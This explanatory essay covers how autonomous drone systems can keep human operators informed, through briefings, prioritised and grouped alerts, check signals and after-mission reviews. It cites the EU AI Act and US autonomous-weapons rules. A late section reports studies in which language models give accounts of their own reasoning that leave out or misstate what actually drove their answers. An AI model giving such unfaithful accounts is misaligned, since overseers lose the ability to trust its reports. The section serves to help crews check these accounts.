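An operator who takes over in the middle of the mission knows the plan only from its record. Suppose the first operator left the southern slope out of the search because walkers had already covered it. If the record gives only the route, the new operator will see a gap and may waste a drone on it. A line giving the reason would prevent this, so a handover needs some explanations that the original team didn't need.

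IMPACT's task list kept the message that had prompted each task, but participants who tested it wanted to see more clearly which plays belonged to which task. Frost and colleagues redesigned the list so that a task and its plays share a colour. They had not yet tested the new version, but linking plays to tasks this way could help a relief operator see why a vehicle is where it is.

People and software may also keep following a plan after the reason for it has gone. Miller's distinction between goals and plans explains how. If the operator orders a sweep of the north ridge, the drone should complete it even if the hikers have just walked into a village to the south. If she adds the goal, "until we find the hikers", the order ends once they are found. People make similar mistakes. A Boeing 737 crew, for example, accepted a new altitude from air traffic control but left the old one in the computer.

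The counter-drone plan could fail more dangerously. If a medical helicopter needs to land near the fuel store, the system's permission to launch nets there without approval should end immediately. A briefing should therefore name the events that cancel each permission and the person who can withdraw it. The operator also needs the system to confirm that the permission has ended, because her order alone doesn't prove that it has.

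When a plan fails, the priorities behind it can still guide what happens next. Miller gives the example of a quarterback in American football who can't make the long pass the team agreed on and runs with the ball instead. He has abandoned the play, but his teammates know he is still trying to gain ground.

The plan also serves as a record of unfinished work. Suppose lightning forces all four drones to land while drone 2 is on the third pass of its ridge sweep. The afternoon's schedule no longer applies, but the operator knows that the drone has covered the first two strips of the ridge but not the last, and that the river path comes next. She can send a rescue team on foot to the right place without querying the drones.

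## What still has to be said during the mission

The operator in the valley knows from training how her drones choose tasks, and from the briefing where they should be at 14:45. She could not have learned from either that drone 4's battery would run down early or that a medical helicopter would arrive at 14:30. Facts like these come up during the mission, and some should change what she does. Designers have to get those to her without burying them among the rest.

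In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) argues that how much the operator needs to hear also depends on how autonomous the system is and how much it and the people around it rely on each other. A drone photographing an empty slope by itself can go a long time without sending a message, but one lowering a radio to a hiker while a climber waits underneath must send them more often.

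### When a message is worth the delay

A sensible rule is to show a message when the expected improvement in the operator's decision outweighs the expected harm from the delay while she reads it. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) turned this rule into a formula for NASA's Mission Control Center, where engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If a fault appeared during a critical burn, the engineers had to decide quickly whether to stop the burn. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

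Let E be the information already on the screen and *e* a message that the software could add. The software works out which action would look best to someone who had seen only E, and which would look best to someone who had also seen *e*. It then scores both actions using all the data it has, including data that isn't on the screen:

value of showing *e* = U(best action given E and *e*, after reading both) − U(best action given E, after reading only E)

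U is expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Because outcomes get worse with delay, U falls as reading takes longer. A message that would not change the action has no benefit in this formula and only takes up time.

Suppose drone 4 reports low power while it is searching the last area before dark. Recalling it would leave the area unsearched, which costs 20 points. If it continues and the battery really is low, it will crash, which costs 60. The operator believes the reading and is about to recall the drone. But the software has a record of the reading jumping up and down, as a faulty sensor's would, and estimates only a 20% chance that the battery is low. On that estimate, continuing costs an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 points, which is 8 fewer than recalling. The message "Drone 4, power sensor probably faulty" therefore gains 8 points before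 the cost of reading it:

| Situation | Gain | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: 10 s to read, 0.3 points lost per second | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Storm: 10 s to read, 1 point lost per second | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Storm, shorter message: 4 s to read | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Calm, but she follows the message only half the time | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Calm, but she already knows that this sensor fails in the cold | 0 | 3 | −3 |

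In the storm, only a shorter version of the message is worth reading, so designers should try shortening a message before dropping it. The last row shows that training can replace messages, because an operator who would let the drone continue anyway gains nothing from another reason to do so.

For cases like the one in the fourth row, Horvitz and Barry extended the formula to operators who don't always choose the best action. This version needs a model of what a particular kind of operator will believe and do after seeing each display. NASA's instructors built models of trainees' beliefs by taking the experts' model of the engines and removing the distinctions trainees had not yet learned.

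### What the formula leaves out

The software scores every message by its own estimates. If it is wrong about drone 4's sensor, it will give a high value to a message that leads to a crash. It also can't value a warning about a mistake it hasn't detected, although catching such mistakes is one of the main reasons for having an operator. Horvitz and Barry recognised this problem and wanted future systems to estimate when a person's judgment was likely to be better than the software's.

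The formula also covers only one decision at a time. A report that drone 1 is ten minutes from home may change nothing now, but the operator will need it if drone 4 fails and she has to replace it. Reading one message also delays the others. If eight equally urgent messages are waiting, ten extra seconds on the first one delays all eight, for a total of 80 seconds.

Some explanations have benefits besides better choices, and a designer who counts only the points gained would miss them. Verhagen found that people in simulated situations with moral stakes took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences.

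Few design teams could assign points to every outcome for a fleet of drones. Horvitz and Barry suggest simpler uses of the same idea, such as adding a message only when it could change the best action, or finding the smallest set of readings that leads to that action. Designers can also do the calculation in advance, when they lay out the screen.

In a prototype, Horvitz and Barry used the formula to colour the most valuable readings and left the others visible. This is safer than hiding the others, because an engineer can still find a reading that the software undervalued. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the system, but give no figures for how much it improved users' decisions.

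### Exception reports

To send exception reports, a system needs the plan, the agreed limit and accurate data on what is happening. A drone with a faulty position sensor can fly far off course without reporting it.

A short explanation can help when a departure from the plan would otherwise look like a fault. Kox (2024) studied 82 people whose robot partner left the path they had agreed on. When the robot explained the deviation, their trust in it stayed stable and their workload did not increase. However, each person worked with only one robot, and the main weakness of exception reports appears when there are several.

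Departures from the plan tend to happen at the same time. Suppose each of eight vehicles has a one in ten chance of sending an exception report in any two-minute period. If the causes were unrelated, all eight would report in the same period about once in 100 million periods. But if a wind front crosses the valley once an afternoon and forces every vehicle off its route, all eight will report together every afternoon. A designer who looks only at the average number of reports will miss these bursts.

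An operator who spends 12 seconds on each report needs 96 seconds to handle eight that arrive together. If every vehicle needs an answer within 60 seconds, she will answer five in time. Suppose one vehicle will also hit a ridge unless she redirects it within 20 seconds. She can finish only one report by then, so if she takes the reports in random order, she has a one in eight chance of saving it.

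Raising the limits doesn't solve this, because a strong front pushes every vehicle past any reasonable limit. Designers therefore have to test exception reports against the worst minute they can foresee as well as a typical hour.

### Priority and grouping

Putting the most urgent report first would save the vehicle near the ridge. But to do that, the software needs an estimate of the harm from delaying each report, as well as the probability of each fault. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a camera fault, which would do 1 point of harm for each minute of delay, and a 5% chance of an engine fire, which would do 100. The expected harm per minute is 0.6 points for the camera fault and 5 for the fire, so the fire should come first even though it is less likely. An early version of NASA's system ranked faults by the expected harm from delay.

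Priority ranking fails when the consequences of missing a message are estimated wrongly, or when new urgent messages keep pushing the others down the list. The Qantas crew could not see how many messages were waiting behind the one on their screen. A count of the remaining messages would give an operator some idea of how much she hasn't read.

Grouping reduces the number of messages instead of reordering them. The operator might see "Wind above limit on ridge, vehicles 1 to 8 turning south, vehicle 6 needs a landing site." If she needs 12 seconds for the group message and another 12 to choose the landing site, she finishes in 24 seconds instead of 96.

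To group messages, the software has to identify which events have a common cause. If vehicle 5 turns south because its motor is failing, in the same minute that the others turn south because of the wind, a message that attributes all the turns to wind will hide the motor fault. The software should include a vehicle in the group only if its own readings fit the common cause, and list the rest separately.

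Operators also lose time if the screen rearranges itself whenever priorities change. NASA's system kept each group of engines in a fixed place on the screen and expanded the one with a problem. Engineers could get more detail about a failing engine without searching for the others.

Designers can also choose in advance which conditions deserve attention. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) describes software agents that flag particular internal states to the operator. This gives designers precise control over what the operator notices, but they must foresee which states will matter.

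### Holding messages back

Some systems suppress less important alarms during critical phases, as those on the Qantas aircraft did during take-off. In the valley, the software might hold back routine reports while the operator guides a drone down beside an injured hiker. To do this, it has to identify which phase she is in and which messages can safely wait.

Alarm suppression can get the flight phase wrong. After Qantas 32 landed, a frozen speed signal made the electrical system behave as if the aircraft were still flying. If suppression relied on a signal like that, it could hold back messages the crew needed on the ground.

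Held messages also pile up. If four messages a minute arrive during a three-minute landing, the operator has 12 waiting when it ends, and reading them takes 144 seconds at 12 seconds each. By then, some of them will be out of date, such as a message about a gust that has already passed. The software should delete those and combine the rest.

A less disruptive method is to wait for a break in the operator's work. The software needs information about what she is doing and how long the message can wait. If she must act within 90 seconds and needs 30 of them to deal with the problem, the message can wait up to 60 seconds, after which the software has to interrupt her. Without this deadline, it could wait for a break that never comes, because busy periods have few breaks and many urgent messages.

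Breaks in an operator's work are hard to detect because she may be concentrating hard without touching anything. Software can estimate workload from events, as it did in the Army aviator study, but a program that treated a still cursor as a break would often interrupt her in the middle of a difficult decision. A better sign is the end of a task, such as when she confirms a route or closes a map.

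### Sound and touch

If the operator's eyes are on a map, a sound or a vibration can alert her without making her look away. A tone might mean that a drone needs a decision, and a wristband might vibrate on the left or right to show which side of the map the drone is on. The software has to detect whether she is wearing the band and whether anyone is talking to her on the radio.

Sound and touch can carry only a little information. If each of eight vehicles had a different pattern for each of three levels of urgency, the operator would have to learn 24 patterns and would probably confuse some under stress. Even two sounds can be confused, as when the Qantas pilots mistook the cabin crew's emergency call for another system warning. Designers should use sound and touch to get the operator's attention and put the details on the screen.

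Speech can carry more information, but it occupies the audio channel, as it did in Bond and colleagues' fishing game. Spoken reports suit rare messages that the operator must hear in full, such as "Drone 2 is landing near the climber."

### Explanations in ordered pieces

Designers can also split an explanation into short pieces and let the operator stop when she has read enough. For drone 3, the pieces might be "turning south", "wind above limit at ridge" and "will reach road at 14:52". Suppose each takes 4 seconds to read. If she reads only the first piece 60% of the time, the first two 25% of the time and all three 15% of the time, she averages 6.2 seconds per explanation instead of 12.

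A message has to start with what the operator needs first. Chen and colleagues thought an operator short of time might manage with just the proposed action and its predicted result. If so, the message should give the arrival time before the wind.

This method fails when the operator stops reading before a piece that would reverse her decision. She may read "Possible hiker on north slope" and send a rescue team without reading the last piece, which might have been "low confidence, sun-warmed rock likely". Any doubt large enough to change the decision belongs in the first piece, even if that makes that piece longer.

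### Explanations on request

A system can let the operator ask for the information she wants instead of predicting what she needs. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, compared two ways of explaining software that suggests plans for several vehicles. One version made people step through the whole explanation in a fixed order, while the other let them request the parts they wanted. In a 2018 workshop paper with the same title, the researchers describe such requests as basic control over which components of the software's reasoning a person sees.

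People who could request more information trusted the system more and performed at least as well. Tatasciore and colleagues found that these people asked for more information on 68% of trials and decided faster than people who had to step through everything, with similar accuracy.

Some of the time they saved probably came from skipping steps the other group could not avoid. The experiment is therefore good evidence against compulsory explanations, but it doesn't show that letting operators request explanations is better than displaying the same information all at once.

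Tatasciore and colleagues made that comparison in two experiments with the vehicle-choosing task. Each student chose vehicles for 150 missions, advised by software that was right 80% of the time. On 50 missions they saw a brief screen, on 50 a detailed one that showed how the software had reached its advice, and on 50 they could choose between the two.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
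| Students | 73 | 88 |
| When they chose | before the advice appeared, after a 6-second preview | at any time during the mission, by clicking a button |
| How often they chose the detailed screen | 39% of missions | 43% of missions |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Ability to tell good advice from bad, compared with either fixed screen | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
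| Rated workload when they could choose | higher | no reliable difference |

In the first experiment, students accepted 88% of correct recommendations with the brief screen, 92% with the detailed screen and 91% when they could choose. They did not reliably reject more wrong recommendations in any condition, and being able to choose did not save time. In the second experiment, students made correct decisions faster with the detailed screen than with the brief one, but their speed when they could choose did not differ reliably from either.

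The students chose the detailed screen for missions that looked difficult. In the first experiment, they rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the missions where they chose the brief screen. But they chose the detailed screen about as often on low-risk missions (37%) as on high-risk ones (40%), even though mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus. This is a concern for real operators, who most need to check decisions that look easy but could have terrible consequences.

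The results don't rule out a benefit from choice. In these two experiments, the detailed screen did not clearly help the students tell good advice from bad, so they had little to gain by choosing it. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of their group's experiments, the detailed screen did help, mainly because people accepted more correct advice. The students also had no other tasks, while a busy operator might spend the time she saved on other work.

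For now, designers have no good reason to expect that operators will choose well what information to request. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation To Individuals*, similarly warn that the amount of control operators want may not match what they need. An operator is also unlikely to question wrong advice that looks normal. The system can therefore wait for operators to request background reasons, such as why the software chose one suitable drone over another, but it should show warnings without being asked.

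### When silence is ambiguous

An operator who relies on exception reports and has heard nothing from drone 2 for ten minutes can't tell whether it is following the plan, has lost its radio link or has crashed.

A common remedy is for each vehicle to send a short check signal at regular intervals. The operator's computer can monitor these signals and alert her only when they stop, so they take none of her time while everything works.

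The designers have to decide how many missing signals should trigger an alert. Suppose eight vehicles each send a signal every 10 seconds, and the link loses one signal in ten at random:

| Alert after | False alerts for all eight vehicles | Time to detect a real loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missing signal | about 260 an hour | up to 10 s |
| 3 in a row | 2 or 3 an hour | 20 to 30 s |
| 5 in a row | about one every 39 hours | 40 to 50 s |

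It might be right to alert the operator after three missing signals from a drone near a helicopter, and after five from a drone over empty forest. Real radio losses cluster, for instance when a drone flies behind a ridge, so false alerts would be more common than in the table. The team can prevent some of them in the briefing. If everyone knows that drone 2 will be out of contact from 14:20 to 14:23, the computer should alert the operator only if the silence lasts past 14:23.

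The signal is more useful if the drone's planning software sends it after comparing the drone's position with the plan, because a signal that the radio sends automatically proves only that the radio works. Each signal should also include the time, so that the computer doesn't mistake an old signal for a new one. When signals stop, the map should show the drone's last known position and its age, such as "40 seconds ago", because the operator may otherwise mistake it for the current position.

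If an enemy is listening, check signals may give away the drone's position, so the team has to accept longer silences and agree beforehand on what the drone will do during them.

### What the rules require

Laws and military rules set a minimum for what operators must know and be able to do, but they leave most choices about messages to designers. Two articles of the European Union's AI Act address this subject for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps keep electricity or water supplies safe and AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services.

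Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it properly. Developers must also supply instructions covering each system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. Operators can learn most of this before a mission.

Article 14 concerns human oversight while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

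- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. Civil drones come mainly under aviation law, so Articles 13 and 14 don't apply to them directly.

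The main rule for American weapons is the January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, and they must have feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Their training must cover what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions.

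Under the directive, only the autonomous weapons it calls operator-supervised must have an operator who can stop them once they are active. The operator of such a weapon can end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the weapon malfunctions. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator.

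Neither the Act nor the directive requires an explanation for each action as it happens, so designers can put much of the reasoning into training and briefings. They also don't limit how many messages an operator receives. A system with a working stop button could still give its operator 96 seconds of reports to read before she learned she needed to press it.

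## Reviewing the system's decisions after the mission

The drones have landed, and the operator now has time to read the system's explanations. During the search, drone 2 hovered over the north slope for 20 seconds and then flew on, although its camera had picked up a grey shape that she thought might be a hiker. She was guiding another drone at the time and did not look into it. In the debriefing she can find out why drone 2 left, which is an example of what Miller calls "a posteriori" transparency.

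### From a surprise to a change

Someone replays the record and stops it just before drone 2 flew on. Before anyone tells the operator whether the shape was a hiker, she says what she expected the drone to do and why. The crew then looks at what the software had at that moment: the image, its estimate of whether the shape was a person, the remaining daylight, and the score it gave each option. If "continue" scored 20 points and "stay" scored 12, they can work out what would have made the drone stay.

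Next, they decide what to change. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, note that military debriefings usually sort errors into perception, decision-making and execution. For an autonomous system, the crew should add a fourth possibility, that the system did the right thing and the operator expected something else:

| What the record shows | Where the problem lies | What to change |
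|---|---|---|
| The software classed the shape as a rock | Perception | The software. Until then, operators check grey shapes themselves |
| It recognised a possible hiker but gave more points to finishing the area | Decision | The priorities in the next plan |
| It chose to stay, but the wind pushed it off the slope | Execution | The wind limit |
| It followed a rule from the briefing that she had forgotten | The operator's expectation | The training |

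If the crew reviews only surprising decisions, it will miss mistakes that nobody noticed, such as a drone keeping to its schedule but flying past a hiker. It should therefore also review a few uneventful decisions chosen at random. If one in 20 of these decisions contains a certain kind of mistake, reviewing ten gives the crew a 40% chance of seeing at least one example, and reviewing 20 gives it a 64% chance.

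### The evidence from human teams

Debriefing clearly seems to help people who review their own work. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 participants, performance with debriefing averaged 0.67 standard deviations higher than in the comparison conditions (d = 0.67), which the paper equates to an improvement of about 25%.

The 25% is a difference in rank within the comparison group. An average person without a debriefing does better than 50% of that group, and someone 0.67 standard deviations higher does better than about 75% of it. The figure doesn't mean that debriefed crews work 25% faster. If search crews take 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, an effect of 0.67 saves them 4 minutes, or 10%.

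The meta-analysis counted a session as a debriefing only if participants actively worked out lessons from specific events, aimed to improve rather than to assign blame, and used more than one source of information. The average session lasted 18 minutes. Of the 46 samples, 28 came from medicine, and 40 involved simulated tasks. The effect was somewhat smaller in real work (0.56), and the overall effect fell to 0.54 when three unusually large results were excluded. Many studies did not assign people to groups at random, so some of the benefit may have come from differences between the groups.

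Debriefings with a facilitator had a much larger effect than those without (0.75 against 0.25), but only two samples had no facilitator. Video and similar aids made almost no difference (0.66 with them, 0.62 without). Replay tools may still be useful for reviewing drone missions, because a crew can learn what the software detected only from a record, whereas a surgeon can tell her colleagues what she noticed during an operation.

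The meta-analysis had no category for autonomous systems, and none of the studies it included mentions such a system in its title. Participants mostly reviewed decisions that they or their team had made, and they could decide differently the next day. An operator who reviews a drone's decisions may only learn to predict them, because someone else has to change the software. The benefit of reviewing could therefore be smaller or take longer to appear.

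### After-action review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to give soldiers feedback after training. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted it in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* into a procedure for one person assessing an AI system. A facilitator first explains the rules and the system's objective. For each decision, the reviewer says what should happen, watches what does happen, suggests why it happened, and proposes changes. At the end, the reviewer draws general lessons.

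Researchers tested a step-by-step review procedure on a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two AI players buy troops to destroy each other's bases. In the first study, 11 students reviewed every third decision in a game using a diagram of the AI's reasoning. Many said the steps kept their thinking organised, but several became certain that the AI was following a long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead.

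In the second study, 22 students each saw one of two explanations. One gave only a score for each possible action, and the other also showed what the AI predicted would follow. Students who saw the predictions made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, nine of which reported flaws. The other students made 20, and the four that reported flaws all objected to the AI's strategy, for instance its failure to spend all its money. Students with the predictions could also find factual mistakes by comparing the predictions with what happened. Every participant in both studies used the review steps, so neither study shows how much the steps themselves helped.

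In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) added a comparison group that did not follow the review steps. They recruited 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI course, and asked them to find ten faults in the AI's reasoning. In one, the AI predicted two new soldiers from a building that could produce only one per round. Everyone saw the same explanations, but only 33 people followed the review steps.

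| Average per person | With the review steps | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a real fault | 18% | 12% |

People with the review steps found about three times as many faults as people without them, and did better on each of the ten faults. Khanna and colleagues also write that people with the steps were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger.

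Even with the steps, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and most of the problems they reported weren't among the ten. They also spent longer on the task than the other group and could label the problems they found, so the questions may not explain the whole improvement. In some ways their job was easier than a real crew's, because they knew in advance that the AI would lose and that they should look for problems, and the researchers had exaggerated some faults to make them visible.

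Khanna and colleagues had participants predict the AI's next move before watching it. This was meant to get them thinking, and the predictions weren't used to measure what they had learned. So although the experiment is good evidence that a structured review helps people find faults, it doesn't test Miller's prediction that they will anticipate the system better on the next mission.

Later tools make reviews easier to run, but there is less evidence that they work. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) extends the procedure to larger amounts of data and illustrates it with an example of someone analysing a lost game. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes software that, after each round of StarCraft II, gives a player written reasons for an AI's actions.

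Gu and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a tool for replaying missions in which a person and an AI have 15 minutes to build a house together in Minecraft. It shows video from both points of view side by side, marks the AI's decision points on a timeline, and lets the person type questions to a language model. For example, someone who sees the AI chopping unneeded wood can ask which phase of its program it was in.

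They also proposed an experiment in which people build three houses, with or without a review after each one. The researchers would add random errors to the AI's perception, decisions or actions and test whether people could work out what had gone wrong. This would be closer to what a drone crew needs, but the 2025 paper only describes the plan.

### Robotic vehicles at Fort Carson

The US Army has used debriefings in live trials with robotic vehicles. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 exercise in Colorado with 12 soldiers. Eight formed four crews that drove armed robotic vehicles and fired their weapons by remote control, and the other four operated the crewed vehicles that accompanied the robotic ones. Before the exercise, the soldiers practised in simulators and then on the vehicles.

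The robotic vehicle crews went through seven engagements, each scored out of 100, with 70 needed to qualify. Three crews scored 600 or more in total. The least experienced crew scored 299 because it was slow to identify targets and fire at them. Such problems came up in reviews after the runs, but Brewer and colleagues give no scores from before and after a review. Every crew also had a review, so we can't tell whether the reviews improved anyone's shooting.

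The reviews helped explain why soldiers made little use of the automation. The soldiers did many tasks by hand and rated the robotic vehicles below the midpoint for intelligence, safety and trustworthiness. In the reviews they raised doubts about safety and reliability, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that the vehicles gave them too little information when something failed. But the soldiers mainly reviewed their own performance and their experience of the equipment. Brewer and colleagues conclude that future reviews will have to include the robotic vehicles as part of the team.

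### What to record

A crew can reconstruct a decision only if someone arranged before take-off to save the data. *Can you do this?* (2020), a paper on robots that assess their own abilities, says that the robot needs such data too. To judge whether it could have pushed a rock instead of lifting it, the robot needs a record of what it did and what happened, from which it can calculate how other options might have gone.

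For the decision on the north slope, the crew would need at least these records:

| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Sensor data as the software received it, with times | Could it have detected the hiker? |
| The options it considered and their scores | How close was it to staying? |
| The software version, settings and plan in force | Would it do the same today? |
| The messages on the operator's screen and her commands | What could she have known, and did she intervene? |
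| Gaps in the radio link | Did a message or command go missing? |

All the clocks have to be synchronized. If the drone's clock runs ten seconds behind the control station's, the operator may seem to have ignored a warning that had not yet reached her.

Gu and colleagues' software logs every change, such as a change in the AI's position or current action. For the simpler of their two AI players, which follows a fixed decision tree, it also saves the branch that led to each action. Recording only changes keeps the file short and easy to search. But if a drone in the valley flies past a hiker without detecting her, the miss creates no entry. The crew would need the raw video, or at least regular samples of it, to discover the mistake.

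Records also have to survive until someone can review them. The cockpit recording of the Qantas 32 emergency, for example, did not survive. A drone should stop overwriting its data when the mission ends, and it should transmit the most important records to its base during the flight in case it crashes.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk, track its performance after sale, and monitor its operation. Other articles require developers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months in most cases. The EU has postponed these duties along with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems.

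Article 12 gives a detailed minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other systems, it doesn't require a log of the options considered or the reason for each choice. A company could comply with a log that records the time drone 2 left the slope without giving the reason.

### When the explanation is not the cause

Software can now turn a log into a fluent account of a decision, but the account may be wrong. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models explained a robot's behaviour from its logs clearly but not always accurately. In their own tool, a language model answers questions using the log and a written description of the AI, without access to the video. A person who asks about the decision-tree player can check the answer against the recorded branch.

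If the system is a language model, the crew can ask it why it acted, but its answer also needs checking. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

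The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also leave out what influenced the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, and answering quiz questions is very different from flying drones, but a crew still can't assume that a sensible written reason is the real one.

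Crews can test the system's stated reason for a decision by running the decision again with one fact changed. Suppose the software's explanation for drone 2 leaving the slope is that the light was fading. The crew feeds the recorded data back into the same version of the software with the time set two hours earlier. If drone 2 still leaves in nine runs out of ten, as it did with the original time, the light probably wasn't the reason. Crews can also compare the system's predictions with what happened, as Dodge and colleagues' students did, which likewise doesn't depend on trusting its explanation.

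### Hindsight, time and new crews

An explanation given after the mission comes too late to help the hiker on the north slope, so a debriefing can replace explanations during the mission only for decisions that the operator could safely leave to the system.

Knowing how a mission ended also distorts people's judgement of it. If the grey shape turns out to have been a hiker, leaving looks like an obvious mistake, even if it was the better rule. Suppose 5 in 100 such shapes are hikers and each closer look takes ten minutes. Checking all 100 would take 1,000 minutes and find five people. If the drones would find eight people by searching new ground for the same time, the crew should keep the rule of leaving, even after a mission in which it failed. Stopping the replay before the outcome helps because the operator has to judge the decision on what was known at the time.

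A crew has time to review only a few of the system's decisions. Dodge and colleagues allowed five to seven minutes for each decision in their first study. At that pace, an 18-minute debriefing covers about three decisions, though four drones may have made hundreds during the search. The operator can help the crew choose which ones to review by pressing a button during the mission whenever something surprises her. This marks the moment in the record without making her stop to write a note.

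Crews also change. If a third of the team is new on each mission, only about 30% of the people who attended a debriefing will still be on the team three missions later. Their replacements will know its lessons only if someone has added them to the plan, the training course or the software. The reason for each change should be recorded too, so that a new operator doesn't remove a rule about grey shapes because it looks pointless.
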